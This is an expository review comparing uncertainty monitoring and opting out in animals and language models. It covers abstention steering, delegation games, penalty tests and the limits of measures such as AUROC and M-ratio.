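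The accuracy figures also provide little evidence of a change in confidence. When low-confidence steering made Gemma decline two-thirds of the questions, it got 59.2% of the rest right. Under high-confidence steering, it answered 93% of the questions and got 53.7% of them right. If it had answered only the third of questions on which its Phase 1 confidence was highest, it would probably have got about 67% right (a rough estimate from its AUROC of 0.63). So the extra abstentions included questions Gemma would have got right almost as often as questions it would have got wrong.

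The effect of steering is closer to that of silencing the pulvinar, which made monkeys opt out more often, than to that of silencing the orbitofrontal cortex, which made the time rats waited for a reward a poorer guide to whether they had chosen correctly. Steering would match the rat result if it changed which questions a language model declines but had little effect on how many it declines or how well it answers when it can't decline.

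Other steering results make a general tendency to decline more plausible. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, derived separate directions in a small open model, Qwen3-4B, for three reasons to abstain. For missing knowledge, they compared the model's activity on questions about real things, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, with its activity on matching questions about invented ones. For ambiguity, they removed a detail such as the year of a film. For safety, they compared harmful requests with harmless ones. Steering along any one direction also affected abstention for the other two reasons, while steering along random directions had no effect.

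A refusal to explain how to pick a lock has nothing to do with doubt about the answer. If steering along the same direction also makes a model say that it doesn't know who wrote a novel, the steering must be at least partly changing something more general than confidence. The directions were not identical, though, so each may also represent something specific to one reason for declining.

### Stated confidence on newer models

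In all four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed, verbal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token-probability confidence did (AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, against 0.63 to 0.75). Yet adding verbal confidence to the other predictors improved the prediction of abstention in every model, so abstention must depend on more than the probability of the chosen answer.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that abstention also depends on a separate evaluation of the answer, but their other results are consistent with plain caution too. Gemma's internal activity in Phase 1 predicted its later abstentions well beyond what both confidence measures could explain, with an AUROC of 0.77 for the unexplained part. But a prediction of correctness drawn from the same activity added nothing to the two measures, so the additional influence on abstention doesn't seem to have been better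 information about Gemma's errors.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) extended this work with newer models, including Google's Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 Flash and the Chinese model Kimi K2. A model first answered a question and stated its confidence. In a separate prompt, it saw its answer again and either committed to it or abstained, much like a monkey betting after it answers. Separating these steps meant that the option to decline no longer competed directly with the possible answers, as it had in the earlier study.

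These models also abstained selectively. For every combination of model and question set, the model abstained more often on its wrong answers than on its right ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points. This included models that reason at length before answering. The difference remained when the prompt didn't warn that some questions might have no correct option, so the warning can't explain all of it.

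Verbal confidence predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token-probability confidence predicted both about equally well. We would expect some gap if a model abstains whenever its stated confidence is below a fixed level, because that confidence would predict abstention perfectly even if it predicted correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbal confidence that token-probability confidence could account for. In the models that answered without reasoning, what remained still predicted abstention (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

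Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence mainly reflects a readiness to commit to an answer, but it could also reflect a sincere mistake. If a model misjudges its chance of being right, then reports and acts on that estimate, the error will affect both its stated confidence and its decision to answer or abstain. The remainder would again predict abstention but not correctness. People who feel wrongly sure of an answer and bet on it would produce the same pattern.

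The new study also improved on the steering experiment. Kumaran recorded Gemma 4's activity just after it answered, before any prompt had mentioned abstaining, and built one steering direction from verbal confidence and another from token-probability confidence. The two directions overlapped, so Kumaran removed the overlap from each. Steering along either of the resulting directions still changed how often the model abstained. For verbal confidence, steering toward low confidence had the clearer effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering.

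These directions can't simply encode a preference for the abstain option, since there was no such option when Kumaran recorded the activity. But a general readiness to commit to an answer could already have been present. Kumaran trained a simple classifier on the same activity, and it predicted the later decision to answer or abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while one trained to predict correctness reached only 0.66. The two classifiers used almost unrelated patterns.

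The result for token-probability confidence is therefore the better evidence that a model's confidence in its answer affects whether it declines, because this measure tracks correctness about as well as it tracks the decision to decline. The evidence would be even stronger if steering also changed how well the model's abstentions separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Answer or delegate?

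Ackerman wanted a test that a model couldn't pass by imitating how people talk about uncertainty. In the Delegate Game, the model sees its own and a teammate's answers to 50 earlier questions, but only the teammate's are marked right or wrong. It then answers each new question or delegates it to the teammate, with the goal of getting as many right as possible for the team. The best policy is to delegate when the teammate is more likely than the model to be right, as with a classifier that can defer to an expert.

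Ackerman first tested the models, which dated from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, without a teammate to find out which questions they got right. The questions covered trivia and graduate-level science, and each set came in multiple-choice and short-answer versions.

A model could do fairly well by delegating questions that look hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore controlled for the subject, the type of answer, the length of the question, the share of characters that weren't letters and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. For some models, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right. Hampton would call these public cues. After removing their influence, Ackerman measured the partial correlation between the model's earlier performance and its decision to answer.

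Many models had a reliable partial correlation between correctness and answering on at least some question sets, but the highest was about 0.3. Suppose a model gets half the questions right and answers half of all the questions in the game. Ignoring the controls, a correlation of 0.3 would mean it answers 65% of the questions it had got right and 35% of those it had got wrong. Few models showed a reliable correlation on all four question sets, though newer models tended to do better.

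Correctness is a strict test of whether a model uses its confidence, because a model can be confident and wrong. For models whose output probabilities were available, Ackerman also used entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over the options. The partial correlation between low entropy and answering reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. This suggests that models use their confidence more than the figure for correctness implies, and that their confidence is often wrong.

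The models also used public cues, but nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. Several models, for example, were more likely to delegate trivia questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at them. OpenAI's models generally delegated few questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than the better of its two players would have alone, by 5.4 points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

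The correlations may understate the models' use of confidence. When models chose to answer, their answers differed from their earlier ones almost 30% of the time, so their confidence may have changed too. On the other hand, Ackerman could control only for measured cues. A model might also have learned in training which kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

Two variants are relevant to explanations from the animal literature. In one, the model first chose only whether to answer or delegate, and saw the question again if it chose to answer. This removed direct competition between the answers and the option to delegate, much as Hampton did by making monkeys choose before the test. The effect was smaller but generally remained. In the other variant, the model had no teammate. It gained a point for a right answer, lost one for a wrong answer and could pass. The results were broadly similar,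 but passing depended more on how hard the question would seem to people in general.

### Choosing a different answer

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate what it would say. The model sees a question it answered earlier, but not its answer. It is then told that the answer was wrong and asked for a different one. A model that can tell what it would have answered should avoid that option.

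Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman compared the game with a neutral version in which the earlier response was "lost in transmission". If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game, it gains 30 of a possible 80 points of improvement, a score of 0.375. The best models got about half of a perfect score.

A model could also change its answer by guessing, choosing something implausible or becoming more erratic. Ackerman checked whether models still did better than chance on questions they originally got wrong, whether they tended to switch to their original second choice, and whether their probabilities became more spread out. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all from OpenAI, passed every check on both multiple-choice question sets.

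Even the models' success in avoiding their earlier answers has a simpler explanation. A model told that an earlier answer was wrong could infer that the most obvious answer is wrong and choose the next most plausible one, which is an inference about the question rather than about itself. A useful control would be to tell the model that another model's answer was wrong. If it avoided its own earlier answers better than the other model's, obviousness alone couldn't explain the difference.

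### When errors cost more

If a model uses its confidence to decide whether to answer, it should decline more often as the penalty for errors rises. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. A right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and an error lost between 0.1 and 100 points, depending on the penalty set. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure.

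The models hardly changed their behaviour and kept answering most questions, even on a very hard exam or when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide. At penalties of ten or more, GPT-5-mini averaged −0.54 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. It would have averaged −0.09 if a simple program had applied the right threshold to its stated confidence.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful confidence but don't act on it. The improvement is weaker evidence that the confidence is useful than it looks. All ten models scored below 0 on the exam even with the program's help, and a model that declined every question would have scored 0, so much of the gain could have come from answering fewer questions. The result is better evidence that the models didn't adjust their threshold to the penalty.

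*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. It offered models contracts that they could accept or decline, and found that their decisions were roughly rational given the chances of success they reported, though somewhat risk-averse. The two results may be compatible. Contracts explicitly give models the option to decline, whereas models are expected to answer an exam question, and Gemma's response to reworded prompts suggests that such differences can have a large effect.

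Other work also finds that models don't reliably act on what they can report. According to *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), models' ratings of their own chances of success track their accuracy, but the models don't use these ratings to control their reasoning. An outside program that used the ratings to decide when to retry or stop improved the results without changing the model. *TRIAGE* (2026) tested whether models could allocate limited resources across several problems in advance, and found large and uneven gaps.

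### How the controls compare

A model's weights don't change during these tests, so it can't gradually learn to avoid hard questions as a monkey might over thousands of trials, but it may have learned to avoid them during training. Experimenters usually know how a laboratory monkey was trained on its task, while outsiders rarely know which answers and abstentions a company rewarded when it trained a model. Removing rewards and feedback from the test therefore does less to rule out learned avoidance in a model than in a monkey.

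The table compares the main controls from animal research with their nearest equivalents for language models. Some of the evidence on new tasks and public cues comes from the training experiments by Steyvers, Park and their colleagues.

| Control | In animals | In language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reward for declining | Monkeys declined hard trials that brought neither food nor an easy next trial | Passing earned no points in one of Ackerman's games, but earlier training may have rewarded abstention |
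| No feedback on each trial | Monkeys still declined hard trials when feedback came late and out of order | Kumaran and colleagues gave no feedback during the test, but models may have had feedback on similar questions in training |
| New tasks | Monkeys carried opt-outs or bets from perception to memory | The Delegate Game worked with both trivia and science, though unevenly; trained confidence carried over partly to new subjects and poorly between some response formats |
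| Stimulus cues excluded | Each picture served equally often as a right and a wrong answer, and monkeys chose before seeing the test | Ackerman and Kumaran and colleagues controlled for cues statistically; Park and colleagues used made-up facts to rule out real-world fame |
| No competition from the answers | Monkeys and rats chose before the answers appeared, or monkeys bet afterwards | Ackerman's separate decision to answer or delegate; Kumaran's separate decision to commit or abstain |
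| Internal signal manipulated | Silencing rats' orbitofrontal cortex made waits a poorer guide to accuracy but left choices and, in most rats, average waits unchanged | Steering changed how often Gemma models abstained, but has not shown the same selective effect |

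## Can animals and machines be compared on how well confidence tracks correctness?

The neurons that Zylberberg and Shadlen recorded in two monkeys predicted whether a choice would be correct with an AUROC of 0.72. GPT-4o's token-probability confidence predicted whether its trivia answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.75. AUROC tends to rise when the primary task gets easier, even if the monitoring stays the same, so these similar scores don't show that the monkeys and the model are about equally good at telling when they are right. Opt-outs complicate the comparison further because the benefit of declining also depends on how readily the animal declines.

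### Separating accuracy from confidence

Psychologists measure performance on a two-choice task with d' ("d-prime"). When a monkey judges boxes of dots, its hit rate is the share of dense boxes it calls dense, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sparse boxes it calls dense. Then

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%, so a monkey with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d' of 2. If the monkey starts to favour "dense", both rates rise but d' stays the same.

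This is type-1 sensitivity, which concerns the boxes, whereas type-2 sensitivity concerns the monkey's own answers. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) define the type-2 hit rate as the share of right answers given with high confidence, and the type-2 false-alarm rate as the share of wrong answers given with high confidence.

Suppose a monkey and an AI model each judge 1,000 boxes with a d' of 2, so both get 841 right. Their confidence might look like this (the numbers are invented):

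| | Right, high confidence | Right, low confidence | Wrong, high confidence | Wrong, low confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monkey | 500 | 341 | 23 | 136 |
| Model | 500 | 341 | 57 | 102 |

The monkey and the model both have a type-2 hit rate of 59%, but the false-alarm rate is 14% for the monkey and 36% for the model. If each declined its low-confidence trials, the monkey would get 96% of the remaining trials right and the model 90%. Their chosen-forced advantages would be about 11 and 6 percentage points.

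A less cautious monkey might decline only the 12% of trials on which it was least confident. Its advantage would then be about 4 points, less than the model's, although its monitoring would be just as good as before.

Researchers deal with this problem by drawing a type-2 curve. They move the cut between high and low confidence along the whole scale and plot the type-2 hit rate against the type-2 false-alarm rate at each cut. A four-point scale gives three cuts. The AUROC is the area under this curve.

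Putting the type-2 rates into the formula for d' is simpler but less reliable. The monkey would score 1.30 with the stricter cut and 0.97 with the looser one, because the formula wrongly assumes that confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width. Park and colleagues appear to have used this formula to calculate their language models' type-2 sensitivities. Comparing their small Qwen model's 1.02 with GPT 5.2's 0.94 therefore assumes that the two models were about equally ready to say "yes".

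### Turning confidence back into d'

Even a full type-2 curve depends on the difficulty of the task. An ideal observer is one whose confidence uses all the information behind its choice. The simple model of noisy perception and a boundary predicts these results for ideal observers:

| d' | Accuracy | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

All three monitor as well as is possible. Fleming and Lau explain the limit on monitoring with the example of someone who performs at chance. That person's correct answers are lucky guesses, so nothing in the evidence could distinguish them from the wrong ones.

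Meta-d' is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence. In the example with 1,000 boxes, the monkey's type-2 rates match those of an ideal observer with a d' of 2, so its meta-d' is 2. The model's meta-d' is only 1. The M-ratio is meta-d' divided by the actual d', which is 1 for the monkey and 0.5 for the model. In real experiments, researchers estimate meta-d' by fitting it to all the confidence ratings.

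An M-ratio below 1 means that some of the information behind the choice isn't reflected in the confidence. In *HMeta-d*, Fleming (2017) simulated an observer with a d' of 2 and added noise to its confidence but not its choices, which lowered the M-ratio to about 0.64. The M-ratio would also fall if the cut-offs for high confidence drifted from trial to trial, and meta-d' doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

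A ratio above 1 suggests that confidence draws on information that the choice didn't use. Fleming's examples include hunches and further processing of the stimulus.

An M-ratio of 1 doesn't require a separate monitoring process, because an animal whose confidence is just the distance between its impression and the boundary would score 1. A ratio above 1 suggests that confidence draws on information the choice didn't use, but that information could still be about the stimulus, such as a late impression of the dots.

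### How independent is M-ratio?

The standard method assumes a choice between two categories, bell-shaped noise of equal width for both, and roughly constant difficulty. Mixing easy and hard boxes in an experiment violates the last assumption. A system can then seem good at monitoring its uncertainty because it notices which boxes are easy, which an observer could also notice.

In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on data from people. From the hardest to the easiest trials, AUROC rose by an average of 2.29 standard deviations, while M-ratio, which is meta-d' divided by d', fell by 0.18. Subtracting d' from meta-d' worked less well, as the difference fell by 0.58. *Measuring metacognitive performance* also found that M-ratio depends on task performance, but much less than the difference does.

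M-ratio and AUROC also depend on how confident people are overall. When Rahnev recoded people's ratings to make them look more confident, M-ratio rose by 0.27 standard deviations and AUROC by 0.51. M-ratio removes most of the effect of difficulty but less of the effect of overall confidence.

M-ratio is also unstable. Rahnev checked how consistent it was from day to day in 70 people who did the same task on six days. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its consistency was 0.42 with 400 trials per estimate and only 0.16 with 50. This is a serious problem for ranking individuals, but less so for comparing two conditions in the same individuals. A species comparison based on two or three animals could easily reflect which animals the experimenters happened to test.

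### Declined trials, bets and waiting times

A declined trial produces no answer to score as correct or incorrect, so it can't be entered in the type-2 table. The same is true of trials on which Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys took the sure bet.

Forced trials can partly fill the gap if they are otherwise like the trials the animal could have declined:

- type-2 hit rate = share answered × chosen accuracy ÷ forced accuracy
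- type-2 false-alarm rate = share answered × chosen error rate ÷ forced error rate

GPT-4o answered 43.4% of the trivia questions and got 69.1% of those right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer them all. By these formulas, it answered about 47% of the questions it would have got right and 37% of those it would have got wrong. These estimates are rough because the option to abstain also changed some of its answers.

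These two rates give a single point on the type-2 curve. An experimenter could get more points by changing the value of the food given for declining, so that the animal declines more or less often. Comparing animals at the same coverage and the same forced accuracy would separate monitoring from willingness to decline.

Bets placed after an answer are easier to analyse because each trial records both an answer and a level of confidence. Researchers can use them to estimate meta-d' if the primary task has two options. Kornell's monkeys, however, had to find one familiar picture among nine, so the standard two-choice model doesn't apply. Their type-2 hit and false-alarm rates are still meaningful.

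A high or low bet also shows only two levels of confidence, whereas waiting times show many. *A computational framework for the study of confidence* rates bets with a continuous measure of confidence as the best option for studying animals. But a reward ends the wait, so experimenters don't see the full waiting time on most correct trials. If they withhold some rewards at random, the AUROC remains fair, because it compares a typical right answer with a typical wrong one, regardless of how many there are of each.

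The way a subject expresses confidence can also affect the result. *Implicit manifestation of prospective metacognition in betting choices enhances its efficiency* gave people identical memory tasks with different instructions and found that their metacognition was more efficient when they expressed confidence through bets than when they reported it directly. If monkeys bet and people give ratings, a difference in M-ratio may come from how confidence was measured.

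### People, monkeys and rats

The 70 people in Rahnev's data had an average meta-d' of 1.14. Rahnev then altered some of their confidence ratings by one point, lowering them for right answers and raising them for wrong ones. Changing 2% of the ratings reduced meta-d' to 0.98, and changing 6% reduced it to 0.72. A few misplaced ratings can therefore make monitoring look much worse, which is a problem when testing animals because they may get distracted or press the wrong symbol.

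In 2014, Fleming and Lau wrote that nobody knew whether macaques' metacognitive efficiency was similar to people's. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* later estimated M-ratio, a measure of this efficiency, in four macaques. In the perception task, the monkeys chose between two pictures of different resolution. In the memory task, they watched a four-second video and chose which of two frames had come earlier. The experimenters treated a trial as high-confidence if the monkey waited the full time required for a reward.

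All four monkeys had an M-ratio above zero in both tasks, which shows only that their confidence carried some information about their accuracy. On trials where the experimenters could measure the full wait, the odds that the answer was right were 3% to 11% higher for each additional second of waiting, depending on the monkey.

This M-ratio could be too low or too high. The required time varied, so the same wait could count as high confidence on one trial and low on another, which would tend to lower the ratio. But the experimenters also kept adjusting the difficulty of the perception task, and mixing difficulties can raise the ratio.

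The monkeys' daily accuracy in perception was correlated with their accuracy in memory (0.27), but their M-ratios in the two tasks weren't reliably correlated (0.11). The experimenters took this as evidence that monkeys monitor perception and memory separately. I find it weak evidence, because a measure with low day-to-day reliability would rarely correlate strongly between tasks. In their other analysis, which is more persuasive, M-ratios for the same task in different monkeys were more alike than M-ratios for different tasks in the same monkey.

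The evidence from rats is measured in seconds of waiting rather than units of d'. In *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence*, rats waited longer and responded faster when a visual signal was clearer. The earlier experiment with smells shows that rats have some type-2 sensitivity, but not whether they have more or less than monkeys. To compare them, researchers would need to calculate meta-d' from right and wrong choices at one level of difficulty.

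### Language models on two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, argue that researchers should use meta-d' for AI systems whenever the task allows it. They gave three language models from 2025 tasks with two possible answers and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the" from it. Each result comes from 10,000 or 20,000 sentences:

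| Task | Model | d' | M-ratio | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
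| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

On the first task, the models have almost the same d', but DeepSeek's confidence uses less of the available information. Across tasks, GPT-5's M-ratio hardly changes while its AUROC falls from 0.87 to 0.73. The two measures can even give opposite rankings, since DeepSeek on the first task has a higher AUROC but a lower M-ratio than Mistral on the second.

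Difficulty doesn't explain all of the low AUROCs. Mistral's meta-d' on the missing-"the" task is 0.86, which would give an AUROC of about 0.64 if its confidence were finely graded. The actual AUROC is 0.55, probably because Mistral used essentially only two of the five ratings on that task. Ratings also cluster on longer scales. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) applied meta-d' to different confidence scales and found that over 78% of models' ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers, according to *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026).

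The M-ratios of 0.65 to 0.90 look fairly good, but the sentences presumably varied in difficulty, so part of a model's M-ratio could have come from giving lower ratings to sentences that anyone would find ambiguous. Servajean and Servajean do not claim that the models monitor themselves.

They also tested whether models adjust their answers to risk, which M-ratio doesn't measure. When the prompt described one answer as risky, GPT-5 gave it less often. Their figures imply that on the speech-or-writing task, GPT-5 wrongly avoided the risky answer for roughly half the sentences where it was correct, compared with 10–15% without the warning. Wang and colleagues had found that models hardly changed how often they abstained when errors were penalized more heavily. Switching to a safer answer may be easier for models than giving no answer.

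### Why M-ratio fails for open-ended questions

In a two-choice task, researchers record the stimulus, the system's answer and its confidence on each trial. They calculate d' from the stimuli and answers, then use the confidence ratings to estimate meta-d'. Open-ended trivia questions have no second category of stimulus, so researchers can use only whether each answer was right and how confident the model was.

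An earlier version of Cacioli's paper used M-ratio for such questions anyway. It treated "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds of stimulus and high and low confidence as the two responses, so d' and meta-d' both came from the same table of correctness against confidence. If confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, d' and meta-d' must be equal, so M-ratio is 1 whether confidence tracks correctness very well or barely at all.

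The third version, from July 2026, explains this problem and describes M-ratio as "pinned near 1 by construction". Departures from 1 mostly reflected unequal widths. Across the models and datasets, M-ratio and the ratio of those widths had a rank correlation of 0.95.

Cacioli now measures what share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct goes away once the confidence is known. In the invented dot example, knowing whether confidence was high or low would remove about 13% of that uncertainty for the monkey and 3% for the model. This measure works for any kind of question, but it doesn't fully replace M-ratio, because an ideal observer would still score higher on an easier task.

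In Cacioli's tests, four small open models each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven randomness settings. At the standard setting, the models' confidence reduced uncertainty about whether their answers were correct by 15% to 30% on one trivia set. Science and technology was the weakest subject for all four. Ranking the models by this reduction in uncertainty gave the same order as ranking them by AUROC.

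The third version also corrects a marking program that often rejected correct answers when they appeared inside longer sentences. The program missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. An earlier version had reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence, but that result no longer held after the answers were re-marked. Such errors can easily distort a type-2 measure, because a confident right answer marked wrong looks like misplaced confidence. Experimenters who show monkeys dots don't have this problem, since they know exactly which answer is right.

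### Does compressing a model reshuffle its M-ratios?

In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) reported that M-ratio also changes with quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely. Llama 3 8B answered the same 3,000 trivia questions in a compressed format and in a 16-bit format. Of the four subject areas, arts had the lowest M-ratio in the compressed format (0.61) and the highest in the 16-bit format (1.54). Their ranking by AUROC was the same in both formats.

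This April 2026 paper used the method that Cacioli's other paper now rejects for open-ended questions. The model's M-ratios ranged from 0.47 to 1.54 across the two formats. They didn't all stay near 1, but that doesn't make them good measures of monitoring, because M-ratio divides by d', which was always below 0.9, and dividing by a small number magnifies errors. Cacioli also trained copies of the model further and compared two of them on science questions. Their meta-d' values were only 0.54 and 0.59, and the uncertainty interval for the difference ran from −0.46 to 0.42.

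The paper's figures also suggest that quantisation may not be the cause. Science had the lowest M-ratio (0.79) on an earlier set of questions and the highest (1.35) on the new set, though both used the compressed format. (Elsewhere the paper names arts as the lowest in both sets, which doesn't fit these figures.) The ranking of subjects by M-ratio can apparently change this much without any change of format. The matching AUROC rankings are more reassuring but not conclusive, since two random rankings of four subjects would match one time in 24.

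### Which comparisons are sound?

M-ratio is most convincing when researchers use it to compare a system with itself. In the 2022 macaque study, the experimenters disrupted two monkeys' prefrontal cortex with a magnetic pulse. M-ratio fell when the pulse came 100 milliseconds after the pictures appeared, but not when it came 100 milliseconds after the choice. Accuracy didn't change in either case. The animals, the task and the measure of confidence were the same throughout, so the comparison doesn't depend much on whether a monkey's M-ratio means exactly the same as a person's.

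A fair comparison between a monkey, a person and a model would need a common two-choice task, such as judging boxes of dots. The experimenter could adjust the difficulty for each of them to keep d' at about 1.5, and have them all bet on each answer after giving it. A difference in M-ratio would then be hard to attribute to accuracy or to the method of reporting. None of the studies above did this, so we can't use their results to rank monkeys against language models, or rats against monkeys.

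Monkeys and models might make errors for different reasons. A monkey's perception is noisy, so its answer to the same image is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A model may give the same answer to the same image nearly every time, so whether it is right depends mainly on the image. Its confidence could therefore track its accuracy just by responding to features that make some images harder. Adding fresh visual noise to each copy of an image would make the model's errors vary more like the monkey's. The experimenter could then check whether the model's confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones among copies of the same image.

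Someone choosing a model to use may not need M-ratio. In Cacioli's trivia tests, keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised accuracy from 48% to 74% for the base version of Llama 3, and from 63% to 80% for Gemma 2. Llama's confidence was more informative, but Gemma was still more accurate on the answers a user would see.

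## Can first-order beliefs and desires explain declining?

A monkey might decline a hard trial because it wants food, dislikes waiting and expects an answer to turn out badly, much as a person turns down a bad bet. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has defended explanations of this kind since 2008. In these explanations, the monkey has beliefs and foresight, but only about boxes, food and time-outs.

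Carruthers endorses Smith and colleagues' criticism of associative explanations, and explanations based on first-order beliefs and desires can make different predictions from associative ones. If an experimenter doubled the time-out, a monkey that foresees outcomes could become more cautious on all hard trials after experiencing the longer wait a few times. A monkey that had only learned response strengths would have to adjust them through further errors.

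Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2009), in *Metacognition is prior*, count the 2006 experiment with deferred feedback as evidence against first-order explanations too. That result is a bigger problem for learned avoidance than for Carruthers, because a monkey that already knows what the symbols do can expect a guess to go badly without feedback on its last guess.

### One box of dots, two explanations

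Carruthers's 2008 explanation assumes that beliefs and desires come in degrees. Comstock (2019), in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*, reconstructs how it would work when a monkey judges dots. Suppose a box at level 29, which is sparse, happens to look like level 32:

1. The monkey strongly believes that touching "dense" brings food if the box is dense and a time-out if it is sparse.
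2. It weakly believes that the box is dense, and also weakly believes that it is sparse.
3. It strongly wants food and strongly wants to avoid a time-out.
4. It therefore has a weak desire to touch "dense" and a weak desire not to.
5. Neither desire wins, so the monkey holds back.

Carruthers attributes the last step to a gatekeeping mechanism. When competing plans are too close in strength, the mechanism stops the animal from acting on whichever is stronger at that moment and makes the animal look for more information. This is a natural explanation of hesitation like Natua the dolphin's. It explains opting out less directly, because a monkey that has held back both answers still needs a reason to touch the third symbol.

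In 2012, Carruthers and Brendan Ritchie gave feelings a larger role. *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes uncertainty on this view as an anxiety directed at the possible answers. The monkey imagines touching each symbol and chooses the action that feels best.

Suppose a piece of food is worth 1 to the monkey and a time-out is as bad as losing three pieces. If its impressions vary with a standard deviation of 3 levels, as in the earlier example, a box that looks like level 32 has about a 69% chance of being dense:

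| Action | Chance of food | Chance of a time-out | Average value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Touch "dense" | 69% | 31% | −0.24 |
| Touch "sparse" | 31% | 69% | −1.76 |
| Opt out | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The monkey opts out because both answers seem worse than opting out. The values only stand for how good or bad each action feels, so the monkey doesn't have to do the arithmetic. In Jozefowiez and colleagues' payoff model, a simulated rat makes the same comparison, but it learns the average payoffs from experience, whereas Carruthers's monkey uses its beliefs to work out what to expect.

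The 69% can be about the box, even though the box is definitely sparse and the figure reflects the monkey's ignorance. Similarly, a forecaster who gives a 69% chance of rain is talking about the weather, even though her figure depends on how much she knows. Much of Carruthers's case rests on this distinction between what an expectation is about and what it depends on.

Carruthers thinks that animals imagine the available actions in working memory, which would explain why a second memory task disrupted macaques' opt-outs.

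### Capuchins and the price of guessing

Capuchins readily learned to classify boxes as "middle" but hardly ever declined them. Couchman and colleagues see this as evidence against first-order explanations, for the same reason Smith and colleagues cited the pigeons' failure.

Carruthers and Ritchie suggested instead that capuchins may be less sensitive to risk than macaques, partly because the two forage differently. Carruthers and Williams think a 2016 experiment by Beran and others confirmed this. In the experiment, capuchins chose among six items instead of two, which cut the chance of a lucky guess from 50% to about 17%. The capuchins then began to decline trials adaptively.

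The number of options could matter so much because it changes the value of a guess. Suppose a capuchin finds a time-out only half as bad as a piece of food is good. A guess between two options is worth 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25 pieces of food on average, so the capuchin should always answer. A guess among six is worth −0.25, so it should decline when it has no idea. A macaque that finds a time-out twice as bad as food is good should decline a pure guess in both tests.

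The experiment therefore weakens the argument from capuchins' earlier failure, and Carruthers and Ritchie deserve credit for suggesting the explanation in advance. But it doesn't favour their account over metacognition, because a capuchin that represented its own uncertainty perfectly would also guess when the expected reward was high. Beran and others concluded that capuchins and macaques may differ in how much risk they tolerate rather than in their access to metacognitive states.

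Gambling experiments make even the difference in risk tolerance less clear. In *Contextual Factors Explain Risk-Seeking Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys*, Heilbronner and Hayden (2013) report that macaques strongly prefer a risky reward to a safe one of similar average value. The researchers suspect that very small stakes, rapid repetition and learning from experience encourage this preference. Opt-out experiments usually have the same features, yet macaques decline trials in them. In *Risky business*, Xu and Kralik (2014) still found the preference with larger rewards and fewer trials, although the macaques didn't prefer the gamble when the safe option was worth more on average.

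*Do tufted capuchin monkeys play the odds* found that ten capuchins were also prone to risk when choosing between safe and risky food. So we can't simply call macaques cautious and capuchins reckless. Macaques might enjoy gambling for juice but hate time-outs, and the relevant difference would then be how each species feels about waiting. Giving both species the same gambles, with time-outs for losing, would test this.

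Risk tolerance may not be the whole explanation either. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes a memory experiment in which two capuchins declined more often after longer waits, when they were less accurate. But they were not very selective. They still accepted many tests they were likely to fail, and only one of them was more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones.

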